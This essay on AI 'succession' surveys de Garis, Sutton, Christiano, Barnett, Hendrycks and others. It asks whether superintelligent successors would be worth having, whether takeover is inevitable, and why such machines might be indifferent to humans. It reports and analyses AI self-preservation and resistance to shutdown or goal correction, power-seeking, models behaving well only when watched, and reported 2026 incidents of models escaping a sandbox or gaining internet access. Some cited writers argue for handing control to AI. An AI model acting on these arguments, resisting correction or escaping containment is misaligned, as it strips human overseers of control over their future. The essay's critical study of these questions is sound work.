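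Scott Alexander's list, in his Astral Codex Ten essay, overlaps with Yudkowsky's. He wants a successor to be conscious, and thinks one without consciousness might be a total loss. He would also accept successors more readily if they were clearly distinct individuals. Millions of copies of a chatbot already run at once, and a society of them might be more like a hive mind than a nation.

He also hopes for art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Successors with almost any goal would pursue some of these, since even a paperclip maximiser would study physics to improve its factories. But they might not make art. If people make it partly to show off to each other, minds with a different sense of individuality might never begin making it, and he suspects that our love of music is a side effect of how evolution built our brains.

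Alexander doesn't expect merging with machines to secure any of this. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a grandmaster working with a program could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects the human part to be just as useless by the time anyone can merge a brain with an AI. A Cyborg could answer that people might want to merge for the experience, even if it made them less competitive.

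### Aliens worth having

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, takes a more generous view of machines that don't share our values. In "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" (2018), he calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building an aligned AI. He guesses that letting unaligned AIs flourish on their own terms might recover about 25% of the value lost by failing at alignment, but says that with more thought his estimate could fall to zero or rise above 90%.

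His reason is the golden rule. He thinks we should be reluctant to wrong aliens even if they could never repay us, because we would want them to treat us decently if our positions were reversed. An unaligned AI might be like an alien whose existence depends on us.

Christiano then describes a method he admits is impractical. We could simulate an Earth, let evolution run until a civilisation appears, and hand over our world to its members. If every civilisation in the universe did this, each would lose its world and gain another, which might be better than each risking extinction. Selfish civilisations would exploit the arrangement, so we would first test whether the simulated people would treat others as generously as we would be treating them. He thinks they would probably be good successors, because they would have evolved much as we did.

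The plan has a moral problem as well as a technical one. If simulated creatures can be conscious, rerunning evolution would probably repeat hundreds of millions of years of animal suffering. If they can't, the simulated people we handed the world to would have no experiences. Christiano's example shows that a worthwhile successor needn't share our exact values, but we can learn little from it about the AIs that companies are building.

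Christiano warns against assuming the best about unaligned AIs. He thinks comparing AIs with corporations is as accurate as comparing them with children, and that we might get an automated PepsiCo that spreads across the galaxies maximising profit. He also argues that a conscious AI may deserve kind treatment, but that doesn't mean we should welcome whatever it would do with the universe. He worries that companies will build AIs that are very good at winning sympathy, and that people who doubt them will look like monsters. He still prefers aligned AI, because it would leave us time to decide.

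Matthew Barnett is more optimistic in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. He points out that a paperclip maximiser could be conscious and enjoy its work. Some people get real satisfaction from owning a luxury watch, and he thinks that goal is no worthier than making a paperclip. He also doubts that consciousness is rare, since octopuses and humans probably both have it, although their last common ancestor was a simple flatworm. Because developers train AIs largely on human data, he expects even unaligned ones to have values somewhat like ours.

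The octopus is good evidence that consciousness can arise more than once, but only among animals with neurons and bodies to protect. The paperclip example is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a maximiser whose only goal is making paperclips will keep its workers conscious and happy only as long as that helps production, so they would be safer with a ruler who wanted them to be happy.

Barnett's stronger point is that a future under human control might contain less happiness than people suppose. He argues that few humans are trying to fill the universe with happy minds, and that the most common reason we deliberately create other conscious creatures is to eat them. He concludes that, on the total view, it isn't clear that aligned AI would do better than unaligned AI. He still thinks human extinction would be very bad, mainly because everyone alive would die.

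A commenter on *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a later essay about Christiano's post, suggests that very different minds might share the value of taking all sentient beings' interests into account, but worries that even this is too human-centred. This value would at least rule out a successor that treated humans, or its own workers, as raw material.

### Multiplying by the size of the future

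A Cosmist can accept all these doubts and still argue that successors are worth the gamble, because their future could be so large. Suppose humans would stay on Earth and live ten billion good lives a century for 100,000 years, or 10¹³ lives in total. Suppose also that the successors have a 10% chance of being conscious and, if they are, a 10% chance of having good lives. Together, these give a 1% chance of a good future. Multiplying that by the number of successors gives the expected number of good lives.

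| Number of successor lives | Chance they are conscious | Chance their lives are good, if conscious | Expected good lives | Compared with 10¹³ human lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 10% | 10% | 10¹² | one tenth |
| 10²⁰ | 10% | 10% | 10¹⁸ | 100,000 times |
| 10⁵⁸ | 10% | 10% | 10⁵⁶ | 10⁴³ times |
| 10⁵⁸ | one in a trillion | one in a trillion | 10³⁴ | 10²¹ times |

Bostrom estimated in *Superintelligence* that the reachable universe could support at least 10⁵⁸ simulated human lives. With a number that large, the Cosmist can be almost certain that the successors would be worthless and still calculate that building them is the better choice.

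Many philosophers think this shows that the method is flawed. In Yudkowsky's example of "Pascal's mugging", a stranger demands your money and promises to use magical powers to help an astronomical number of people. You are almost certain the stranger is lying, but unless you are completely certain, the stranger can name a number large enough to outweigh your doubt. Critics call a theory fanatical if it implies that you should pay. They suggest ignoring sufficiently small chances, or limiting how much value extra lives can add.

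Both remedies have drawbacks. Someone with a sure prize could be offered a series of gambles, each of which makes the prize a thousand times larger but reduces the chance of winning to 99% of its previous value. Each gamble looks better than the one before, but after 2,000 steps the chance of winning is about one in 540 million. To refuse the last gamble and keep the sure prize, you have to say that one of those small steps was a mistake, or that a series of improvements can leave you worse off. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson uses similar reasoning to argue that fanaticism may be less bad than the alternatives.

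This dispute matters less for Cosmism than it seems to, because a 1% chance is too large to ignore. A more serious problem is that the example assumes only the successors could have an enormous future. Humans might also settle space, or direct aligned machines to fill it with happy minds. If keeping humans in charge had a 5% chance of leading to 10⁵⁸ good lives, the expected total would be 5 × 10⁵⁶, five times the successors' total. When both options could lead to an equally large future, the comparison depends only on how likely each is to get there.

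The calculation also leaves out bad lives. Suppose the successors have a 10% chance of being conscious and, if they are, a 10% chance of good lives and an 11% chance of equally bad ones. The expected total is then 0.1 × (0.10 − 0.11) × 10⁵⁸, or minus 10⁵⁵. Swapping the chances of good and bad lives turns it into plus 10⁵⁵. Nobody can estimate these chances to within one percentage point, so we can't use the calculation to judge whether the gamble is very good or very bad.

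If the arithmetic is right, raising the successors' chance of a good future from 1% to 2% would add another 10⁵⁶ expected lives, doubling the expected value of the original gamble. Learning how to make a conscious mind with a good life would therefore be far more urgent than building a powerful one.

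## Is succession inevitable?

Asking whether successors would be worth having matters only if people can still decide whether to build them. Some successionists think that machines will take over from humans whatever anyone says, and that people can choose only how to feel about it.

### De Garis on momentum

De Garis ends his list of arguments for Cosmism with three that depend on momentum, the first of which he calls "human striving". Evolution favoured curious apes because those that explored learned more about their surroundings. He thinks the same genes will push us to build artilects, just as they pushed Edmund Hillary to climb Everest. He also expects the world to grow rich and then bored this century, and to look for a new goal. He finds it "almost impossible not to go Cosmist".

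But curiosity competes with other motives. De Garis wrote in 2001 that humanity would soon set foot on Mars, and 25 years later nobody has, although plenty of people would love to go. He also considers fear one of the strongest human emotions, and it evolved just as curiosity did. So we can't tell from human nature which side will win.

He calls his other two arguments "passive", because they will work whether or not any Cosmist promotes them. The economic one starts with products people want, such as computers that chat with lonely owners, robots that sweep the floor, and machines that teach each child at the child's own pace. Customers will keep buying cleverer versions. By the time the machines become alarmingly clever, millions of jobs will depend on the industry. De Garis predicts that its leaders will make the machines seem "warm and fuzzy" and treat public fear as a "Terran problem".

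This was a good forecast. President Trump sees AI as critical for global competition and as an engine for the American stock market, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). But the customers in de Garis's story want machines that do things for them, and nobody would pay for a tutor that had no regard for its pupil. The argument explains why companies will make AI more capable as long as they expect to control it. It gives them no reason to make AI they can't control, though they might do so without noticing.

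A booming industry can also meet strong resistance. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from the American congressional elections of November 2026 in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Many objections to data centres concern energy and water, so these weren't votes against superintelligence.

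De Garis thinks the military argument is even stronger. He expected the United States and China to remain rivals for another 20 to 50 years. Neither government could safely stop building intelligent weapons, because the other might continue. If the public objected, governments would make the work more secret, and the laboratories might hire only Cosmists.

He was right about the rivalry, but the argument assumes that a government would want an artilect. Suppose a government counts losing the race as a loss of 1 and everyone's death as a loss of 100. Building a machine would turn a defeat into a draw, a gain of about 1, but would add an expected loss of 100 times the extra chance of extinction. If that extra chance is more than 1%, the government does better not to build, even if its rival does. A government that shared de Garis's fears would have little reason to race. Governments race because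 they think the risk is small, or because they expect their own machine to arrive first and be safer than the rival's, and evidence could change both beliefs.

De Garis also expected weapons research to stop last. Yet when Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they agreed on a limit for military AI. The US Treasury secretary said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The limit is weak because it restricts how armies use AI but not how intelligent anyone makes it. It also appears in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

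### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton gave a more compact argument when he spoke to Patel in September 2025:

1. Humanity has no government or organisation that can impose one view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

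He concludes that succession by AI, or by humans augmented by AI, is inevitable. Including augmented humans makes the conclusion easier to reach, since it would cover a future in which people had improved their own brains and nobody had died.

The second step claims more than the argument needs, since engineers may reach superintelligence without understanding it, just as they built present AI systems.

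The third step depends on the first, because researchers will continue past the human level only if nobody stops them. Although Sutton is right that no world government exists, rival countries can sign treaties, and each can pass its own laws.

Even if succession is nearly certain "over time", it could be a long way off. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone builds a superintelligence that takes over. The chance that this happens is 63% over a century and more than 99.99% over a thousand years. The average wait would be 100 years, compared with 10 years if the yearly chance were 10%. But if the yearly chance started at 1% and better safeguards cut it by a twentieth every year, the total chance would never rise above about 18%.

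Sutton's fourth step doesn't always hold. Among humans, the cleverest people rarely govern, because power also depends on money, laws, armies and other people's loyalty. Humans did gain power over other animals, but we had hands, language and large groups as well as intelligence. We also didn't have to take power from a species that had built us and could switch us off. A machine that ran as millions of copies, earned money and persuaded people might gain those other advantages too. The step is plausible for machines that far outdo us and act for themselves, but much less certain for machines that their owners still control.

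Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google raised a different objection when he debated Sutton in 2023. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he said there are "virtually zero instances" in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This is wrong if other species count, since people wiped out the dodo and the great auk. Either way, Sutton's step is only about power, so it could be true even if machines never killed anyone.

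Humans could also lose power without any machine gaining it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. To have it, a group must be able to choose and revise its goals, notice what is happening, decide what to do and act. It also needs enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and its parts must work toward roughly the same ends. A ministry that relied on AI forecasts its officials couldn't check might lose control of its policy, even if the AI were far less intelligent than the officials and had no aims of its own.

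Chin and colleagues also think humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. If machines owned most factories but people could still reliably get food, homes and a say in their own lives, Sutton's fourth step would be true and Terrans would still have much of what they want.

Sutton's campaigning fits awkwardly with his claim that succession is inevitable. In a 2025 speech he criticised both letters calling for a pause in AI and limits on its computing power as "centralized control" driven by fear, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear*. If nothing could stop succession, the letters would be harmless. He could reasonably answer that they might still cause damage and delay, but then people's decisions affect at least the timing. He instead recommends "decentralized cooperation",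 in which parties with different goals work together for mutual benefit, but a treaty between rivals to limit AI would also fit that description.

### Technologies that people held back

Human cloning is probably feasible. In 1996, Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep by moving the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg whose nucleus they had removed. Chinese researchers announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys by a similar method. Yet nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Dozens of countries forbid human cloning, but there is no binding worldwide treaty against it, and the United States has no federal ban.

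Biological weapons are a more mixed case. President Nixon renounced the American ones in 1969, before any treaty required it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned developing and stockpiling them. It had no inspections, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly ran a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Still, no army has used such weapons on a large scale since the Second World War.

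Human cloning and biological weapons show that restraint is possible without a world government, but AI would be harder to restrain for two reasons. First, there is more to gain from building it. Few people want a clone, and clones wouldn't help anyone win a war. Germs can infect the army that releases them, and the powers that gave them up had nuclear weapons instead. AI earns money and helps armies long before it becomes superintelligent. Second, it is harder to say what a ban would cover. A cloned baby clearly violates a ban on cloning, but AI improves gradually, so people would have to agree on where useful AI ends and superintelligence begins.

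In another way, AI is easier to restrain. A small laboratory can grow dangerous germs, but training the strongest AI systems takes huge data centres that inspectors could find, full of specialised chips that few companies can make. This advantage would shrink if researchers learned to train equally strong systems with much less hardware.

### Does natural selection favour selfish machines?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives a reason to expect machines to gain power even if nobody wants them to. Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes. AI systems already differ, developers base new ones on old ones, and popular systems get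 more copies and more imitators.

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything. Suppose one company tells its AI agents not to break the law, and another tells its agents not to get caught breaking it. The second company's agents have more options, so they will sometimes make more money. Rivals will copy that company or lose business. Companies will also hand over more decisions to AI because it costs less than human labour, until people have little influence over the next generation of machines.

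The speed of this process depends on how often new generations appear. If the less scrupulous agents start as 1% of the population and multiply 5% faster per generation, they become the majority after about 94 generations. That takes most of a century if a new version comes out every year, but less than two years if one comes out every week. If courts fined these companies enough to make the less scrupulous agents spread more slowly than law-abiding ones, the same process would remove the less scrupulous agents.

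In "The Selfish Machine?" (2024), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that AI development may be closer to domestication than to evolution in the wild. Breeders chose which dogs would have puppies, and they favoured obedience over aggression. Developers and customers choose AI systems with foresight too, so even fierce competition might produce docile machines. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

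This is a good criticism, but breeders can select only for what they observe. Hendrycks points out that merely appearing useful can also help a product spread. An AI that behaved well only when someone was checking would do as well in the market as one that always behaved well. Domestication is therefore reassuring only if developers can tell the two apart.

Hendrycks doesn't claim the outcome is inevitable. He writes that natural selection "may be" a dominant force in AI development, and that unprecedented global coordination could thwart it. He proposes designing AI systems' motives carefully, constraining what the systems can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

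### The pauses of 2026

Calls for restraint grew quickly. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Tens of thousands of people signed it. AI company employees followed in July 2026 with a letter on pacing AI.

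Some companies then did slow down. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September the company again paused training of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026).

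On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones.

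So competition doesn't make it impossible to stop, but these pauses lasted weeks, and the companies intended to resume. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. The competitive pressure in de Garis's economic argument therefore affected even a company that wanted to be careful.

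OpenAI proposed a remedy on the same day Amodei's essay was published. AI companies would agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI can become, with proof of adequate safeguards required before each increase. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, a position incompatible with strict Cosmism.

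Agreed limits on AI need a measure of intelligence. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text, alongside other tests. If a model keeps giving the correct next word a 1-in-10 chance, its perplexity is 10. Lower scores mean better predictions. A perplexity limit would help to draw a line for AI like the one that already exists for cloning. However, companies can make a model more capable by giving it better tools or training it on tasks, which may leave its perplexity unchanged.

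Governments have been less willing. In September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day, China's foreign ministry called the American discussion "fear-mongering", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Many in China also saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to protect America's lead, a suspicion we would expect if the military argument is right.

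The two governments did agree later that month to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and the heads of the leading American AI companies also signed an accord that relies on voluntary measures such as internal and external audits. At a summit in China in November, he still opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, which he called "almost completely good".

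Congress could change American law without him, but not easily. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning superintelligence and pausing the development of advanced AI, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). The November elections gave the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, normally 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat supported a ban, which is unlikely, it would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

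De Garis and Sutton can fairly say that the forces they described have prevailed so far. But the main obstacles to a slowdown are the decisions of two presidents and a few companies. Both presidents will eventually leave office, and several of the companies have asked for common rules. Development could easily continue for years under these conditions, but it would do so because of politics, which voters and governments can change.

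### "It will happen" and "it is good"

Writers on succession make three separate claims, and they combine them in different ways.

| | Will machines take over? | Would that be good? | What should we do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Garis | Almost certainly, unless the Terrans win a war | Magnificent, though the human cost horrifies him | Build artilects |
| Sutton | Yes, or augmented humans will | It could go well or badly, but we should think positively | Don't resist |
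| Shiller | Not inevitably | Yes, if the machines have better lives | Arrange it peacefully |
| Hendrycks | Quite possibly, if competition continues | No | Counteract it |
| Alexandr Wang | Yes, on the "default path" | No | Leave that path |

In an essay quoted by VOA, Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, says he finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people in every field. He argues that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sutton makes a similar forecast but concludes that we should accept the handover.

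He is entitled to, because a forecast that something will happen doesn't show that it should, just as Hume argued that facts about what is don't by themselves establish what ought to be. Large earthquakes in Japan are inevitable, and the Japanese respond with strict building codes. Death is inevitable too, but that doesn't excuse murder. Even if machines are certain to take over, it still matters whether that happens in 10 years or 500, whether the machines can enjoy anything, and what happens to the people alive at the time.

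Inevitability is an especially weak reason to help. If succession will happen anyway, a Cosmist engineer's work can change only when and how it happens. Refusing to build the machine could still cause some delay, even if someone else would build it instead, as many engineers tell themselves. If machines were going to kill everyone, a one-day delay would give eight billion people one more day each, or about 22 million years of life in total.

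Sutton has a more modest reason for not resisting. He told Patel that it would be "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future go the way we want, because people would then fight over whose plan should win. He would rather we worked on local goals, such as our families, which we can control much better. This is sensible advice about the distant future, but staying alive and raising children are local goals too. People who expect powerful machines therefore have good reason to press for safety tests, legal limits and a guaranteed share of land and income while they still have the power to get them.

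## Why might superintelligent machines be indifferent to humans?

De Garis sided with the Cosmists, but his 2001 book gives the Terrans a full chapter. He expects them to argue that artilects will be so complex that nobody can predict how they will treat people or rule out extermination. He thinks Terrans will therefore claim a right of self-defence, just as a householder may shoot a burglar who is killing his family.

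The unpredictability comes from evolving circuits, as de Garis did in his own work, instead of designing them. Engineers can examine a circuit after it has evolved, but they can't predict what the next one will do. A Cosmist might suggest testing each artilect in the factory before selling it. The Terrans would reply that a machine at or above human intelligence might suddenly improve itself during the test, and that nobody could then contain it.

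This is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't show that harm is likely. If we knew nothing about how artilects would treat us, we couldn't rule out that they would be very kind. The burglar comparison also assumes too much, since the burglar has already started killing.

De Garis thinks public fear is in itself a reason not to build artilects. If billions of people dread them, their lives are worse whether or not the dread is justified. But he also suspects that the same fear of the unfamiliar contributes to racism, and nobody should accept widespread fear of a minority as grounds for banning it. Terrans therefore need a reason to expect artilects to cause harm, beyond the fear itself.

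### Mosquitoes, cattle and rocks

De Garis argues mainly from the way humans treat animals. He points out that we swat mosquitoes and flush insects down the toilet without caring, even though insects are remarkably intricate for their size. In his 1989 essay, he adds that we have no qualms about killing cattle, and elsewhere he compares humans with rocks.

Humans are far more intelligent than cattle and kill them without hatred, so great intelligence doesn't guarantee concern for weaker creatures.

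But these comparisons are a poor guide to what artilects would do. People kill mosquitoes because they bite and spread malaria, and cattle for meat. A machine would have neither reason to kill us. People have no wish to exterminate rocks, though they blast them in quarries to sell the stone. A closer comparison is with a farmer who kills field mice by ploughing a meadow. He wants the land, has nothing against the mice, and may never think about them.

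The gap in intelligence doesn't explain our indifference to some animals. People adore dogs and newborn babies, and some Jain monks sweep the ground to avoid stepping on insects. The weaker creature's fate depends on what the stronger one cares about, and we can't infer that from de Garis's claim that machines could be trillions of trillions of times more intelligent than humans.

### A machine that rewrites itself

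De Garis argued in 1989 that even if engineers built an artilect that cared about people, it might later stop caring. An artilect can judge most changes to itself by whether they serve its higher aims, but its top-level aims are "givens", and it has no higher aims by which to judge changes to those. Living things face the same problem, and evolution settles it by survival. De Garis thinks artilects may have no other standard, and survival doesn't require kindness to humans. Their "moral circuits" might change until they felt no sympathy for us. If materials then ran short, they might decide to remove the "hungriest" of the inferior species.

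Small risks would add up. If each rewrite had a one-in-a-thousand chance of permanently destroying the machine's sympathy, the sympathy would have a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites and less than a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) explains why a machine might resist changes to its goal. Like the paperclip maximiser, it would judge any new goal by its present one, so it would usually keep the one it had. A machine that cared about people would therefore reject a change that made it stop caring, just as most parents would refuse a pill that made them stop loving their children.

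Häggström allows an exception for threats and bargains. A stronger machine could promise to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if a paperclip maximiser switched to preserving ecosystems, and threaten to destroy every paperclip it found if the maximiser refused. Switching would then lead to more paperclips than refusing.

So a machine can use its present aims to judge a change to its top-level aims. De Garis's worry still applies to a machine that can't foresee what a change will do, and he assumed that artilects would make random changes to circuits they didn't fully understand. But a careful machine would avoid random changes to the aims it cared about most. Competition could also eliminate sympathy if machines that devoted resources to humans spread more slowly.

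This stability is good only if the machine's initial aims are good. An indifferent machine would protect its aims just as firmly, and would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to correct them.

### Can any aim go with any intelligence?

The modern argument therefore begins with a machine's possible initial aims. According to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in 2012, nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, unlike money, which most people want for what it buys. In a chess program, for example, a search routine works out where each move could lead, and a scoring rule rates the resulting positions. If a programmer reverses the scoring rule, the same routine will search just as effectively for ways to lose.

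*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes two claims that people use the orthogonality thesis to make. The weaker claim is that nearly all combinations of intelligence and motivation are possible, which is enough to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness. The stronger claim is that a highly intelligent machine is about equally likely to have any motivation. This is implausible for machines that people train, because developers try hard to produce some aims and avoid others.

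*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario "highly unrealistic" because the scenario assumes that intelligence and values are completely separate. If a mind's abilities and values develop together, that is a good objection to the claim of complete separation. But it doesn't rule out intelligent machines with bad aims, since many intelligent people have had bad aims.

Training can also produce aims that nobody intended. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. The agent also came to value collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful it gathered them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that such mistakes will grow into catastrophes, because that agent was very simple, whereas a language model trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge can explain why it would be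 wrong to ignore the chests. This is a reason to worry less that a machine will misunderstand what people want. However, a machine can understand what people want without wanting it too, just as a con man can understand his victims' wishes without sharing them.

### Why different aims could lead to the same behaviour

A machine can be both indifferent and harmless, as a pocket calculator is. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, and Bostrom in 2012, that capable machines with goals of their own would be different, because many final goals call for the same means. This claim is known as instrumental convergence. Combined with indifference, it gives the following argument:

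1. Whether a machine wants to prove theorems or make paperclips, it will usually achieve more if it keeps running, keeps its goal, becomes more capable, and gets more energy and materials.
2. Humans use energy and materials, can switch machines off, and could build a rival machine.
3. An indifferent machine gives human lives no weight.
4. So once it is powerful enough, it will take what we need to live, or get rid of us, whenever that helps its goal even slightly.

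Yudkowsky wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but you are made of "atoms which it can use for something else". Indifference can be as deadly as hatred. An enemy who hated us might accept our surrender, but surrender wouldn't help if a machine needed the land we live on.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book with Yudkowsky, gives some reasons a superintelligent machine might kill people. It could burn living things for fuel. The gain would be small, since all life on Earth contains roughly 2 × 10²² joules of chemical energy, which the Sun gives off in about 50 millionths of a second. But Soares points out that the machine could collect energy from both the Sun and living things, as long as the living things yielded more energy than they took to collect. He also argues that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, so the first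 would be safer without us.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that our power to override machines would make us a liability to a machine whatever its goal, even if it didn't dislike us. If a machine needs 20 years to finish a project, and people have a 5% chance each year of shutting it down, it has only a 36% chance of finishing. Machines could address this risk without killing everyone, though. A commenter on Soares's essay thinks a society of superintelligent machines could assign several AI guards to every human, and that this wouldn't take many resources compared with feeding us.

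Thorstad objects that even if power would help with many goals, it doesn't follow that most intelligent agents will seek it, let alone seek enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who argues from instrumental convergence alone. But Thorstad holds back because he isn't indifferent to the people he would harm. His example supports the third step of the argument above by showing how much the argument depends on it.

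He also says that most people find the idea of ruling the world unappealing. Yudkowsky answers a similar point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* by arguing that nobody has offered most people the universe, so we can't infer much from their lack of ambition. He expects companies to keep replacing easygoing AIs, because a machine that gives up easily can't cure cancer. If an AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would consider it a failure and build another. He is probably right that companies will want persistent machines. But a persistent machine could still accept limits, just as a good surgeon will work for ten hours to save a patient without stealing a kidney from someone else.

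### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this argument using a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action will lead to any given state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes reward over time.

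"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as, roughly, the reward an optimal agent could collect from there on, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state will collect ½ per step on average. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in can pick the better one, which raises the average to ⅔, so having more options means having more power.

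Suppose an agent cares only about its long-run average reward, and can either let someone switch it off or go on to choose among 99 other final states. If rewards are assigned at random, each of the 100 states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so being switched off is best for only 1% of reward functions. The general proof works without random rewards. If the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, we can turn any reward function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger by swapping some of the rewards. So at least as many reward functions favour keeping options open.

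This shows that a machine doesn't need a human-like lust for power to avoid being switched off. But it doesn't mean that a real machine has a 99% chance of resisting, since most of the reward functions in the count are arbitrary lists of numbers that no developer would choose. The result also depends on how far ahead the agent looks, because the extra options further on make no difference to an agent that cares only about the next step.

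The theorem covers only optimal policies, and no real machine is optimal. A sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extends the result beyond optimal policies to many kinds of decision-maker that someone could redirect towards different outcomes by changing their settings. It still counts possible settings and does not show which ones training would produce.

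The more serious gap is between keeping options open and taking over the world. A machine that prefers to stay switched on has sought power in Turner and colleagues' sense, even if it has harmed nobody. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), sceptics' papers show that the claim that machines with many different goals would seek power still lacked a satisfactory general formalisation. The 2025 paper proposes one and finds at least some truth in the claim. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whom *The Veto Variable* cites, argues that randomly chosen desires would only bias a machine towards particular choices. Such a bias could still be dangerous in a very powerful machine, but it doesn't prove that catastrophe would follow.

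### What would it cost to spare us?

Some supporters of e/acc reply that the solar system is so large that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone. Yudkowsky's essay answers them with a calculation. Suppose machines surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson sphere. The Earth is a disc of radius r, about 6,400 km, at a distance d of about 150 million km from the Sun. By the time sunlight gets that far, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², so the Earth receives a fraction

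πr² ÷ 4πd² = r² ÷ 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

of the Sun's output, or 4.5 parts in ten billion. To leave us our sunlight, the machines would have to give up that fraction of their energy. For Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion when Yudkowsky wrote, the same fraction would be about $77. He could easily afford to send you $77, but he won't do it just because he can afford it.

The fraction assumes that the gap in the collectors follows the Earth around its orbit. If the collectors couldn't move aside, the machines would have to leave a ring open along the whole orbit. That would cost about 4 parts in 100,000, or $7 million of Arnault's fortune. On the other hand, people could survive on much less light than the Earth receives now. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, which is less than one 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches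 us. (Growing their food would take far more.)

Yudkowsky insists he is arguing only that a low price doesn't persuade anyone to buy something they don't want at all. A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, another posting of the essay, thinks this is obvious and would rather he answer Paul Christiano, who thinks superintelligences might care about us a little.

### Would a little kindness be enough?

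In a comment on Soares's essay, Christiano guesses that killing us would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month, which is 8 trillionths of ten billion years. He argues that even a slight preference for our survival would outweigh losses this small.

He also thinks a slight preference is quite likely. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, and even on honouring gods they don't believe in. Minds tend to have many messy preferences, and there are many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that created it.

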